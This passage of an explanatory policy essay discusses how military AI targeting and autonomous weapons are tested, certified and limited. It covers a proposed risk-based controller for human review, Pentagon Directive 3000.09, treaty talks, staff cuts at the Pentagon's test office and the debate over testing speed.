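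The CSET framework for commanders also proposes regularly certifying the units that use decision-support systems. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an exam for their role, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit would record and report mistakes. Certifying units can reveal problems that certifying software would miss, such as the departure of half the trained reviewers. The main obstacle is a shortage of staff. According to GAO, the Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines received permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

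Lowrance and colleagues, who work at the US Army War College, propose varying the amount of human review from one target to the next. Their controller uses the AI's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, both on a scale from 0 to 100. It treats each number as partly low, moderate or high. In their example, a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate. This activates four rules, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every rule calls for minimum human involvement (0), moderate involvement (0.5) or maximum involvement (1). If the four rules give 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, then:

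human involvement = 0.25 × (0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

A result below 0.25 means minimum human involvement and a result above 0.75 means maximum, so this target gets moderate involvement. With minimum involvement, the AI carries out every step except the final authorisation, which always requires a person. With maximum involvement, a person verifies every step.

Like Kaza and colleagues' method for referring cases to a person, the design depends on good calibration. If the model is overconfident and the commander is willing to accept high risk, the model's mistakes could get only minimum review. Lowrance and colleagues present a design and leave experiments for later. Test results for each condition could make the design safer. For instance, if trials showed 60% reliability in snow, the controller could treat every detection in snow as low-confidence, whatever score the model gave it.

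### Limits on time, area and targets

A commander can also forbid the use of a system in untested conditions, which reduces the amount of testing needed. If the commander forbids using the example detector in snow or with data more than six months old, only 54 of the 108 combinations need testing.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets limits of this kind for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time frame and geographic area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive also requires the Pentagon's operational test office to judge whether weapons under its oversight have met standards for testing "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". But it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, and it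 doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The Pentagon was still working on the update in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Washington Post. The 2023 version therefore seems to have remained in force past the deadline.

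A Senate committee wants to write the directive's review process into law. Its draft defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require tests in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries". It would also require systems to record how they selected targets and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. Near misses, like those reported with Patriot before 2003, are especially valuable because they reveal faults before anyone dies.

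In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed stricter international rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, as well as those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the type of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. They would also restrict the situations in which these weapons are used, such as to those where no civilians are present, and require effective human supervision.

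Limits on search area, duration and number of attacks reduce the harm a weapon's errors can do without changing its error rate per vehicle. For example, suppose a weapon encounters 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre every hour and wrongly selects 1% of them. If it searches five square kilometres for one hour, it will select 0.5 civilian vehicles on average. If it searches 50 square kilometres for six hours, it will select an average of 30, but a limit of one attack means it can strike no more than one of them. The limits have to suit the place, because an hour over a city can be more dangerous than a day over an empty stretch of sea.

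The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable but leaves the required level of performance to be set case by case. It calls for regular reviews and tests, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, gives the ministry's projects more detailed instructions for applying such principles.

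States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on one, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. In September 2026 the American and Russian delegations had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft, along with a requirement that a person verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*.

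On 21 November the members agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years but left open whether it would be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

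### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work before they reach troops. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader), according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant functions the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services also have their own test teams.

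GAO examined the effects in the first half of 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut. This is higher than the 94 people above, presumably because some posts were vacant. Staffing recovered slightly, to 45 positions, by September 2025.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO they each now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This gap is serious because jamming has a large effect on drones in Ukraine. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more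 likely to reach troops, but did not identify a confirmed case.

The office also withdrew its reports from public view in 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for results broken down by operating condition, since an enemy who learned that a detector fails in snow would know when to attack. However, withdrawing whole reports also prevents outsiders from finding out whether anyone tested the detector in snow. The office could publish the conditions it tested and keep the scores secret.

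Responsibility for testing autonomous systems may also move. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous-warfare command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one organisation would handle development testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A task force with all three jobs could learn quickly from its mistakes, but it would be less independent than a separate test office.

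### Does full testing take too long?

Hegseth has defended faster buying by saying that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers under drone attack are in danger while they wait for testers to approve a defence. The results of a long test can also be useless by the time it ends. If Russian crews repaint their trucks every month, a 400-day trial will approve a model tested on paint schemes that are no longer in use.

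This is a convincing argument against running all 6,372 trials before first use. A force can instead test the system in the conditions of its first deployment, restrict its use to them, and lift the restrictions as it gets more results. Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing takes time and money but think the potential consequences of failure in combat justify it. Their reply is strongest when the attacker can choose when to strike a target, such as a building on file for years. It is weaker for an urgent defence against drones, because people can also die while the force waits.

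Hegseth's memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, is meant to save time while still requiring tests. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must use relevant test results from other parts of the government, and must give interim or time-limited approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

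For AI systems, it is hard to decide what counts as a material change. A model's recall can fall sharply when enemy trucks are repainted or the first snow falls, even if no one has altered the system. Officials who check only for changes to the equipment could reuse a test result that no longer applies.

Some useful checks take very little time. Before the attack on Dhahran, the Project Office could have worked out Patriot's 20-hour limit in an afternoon from data it already had.
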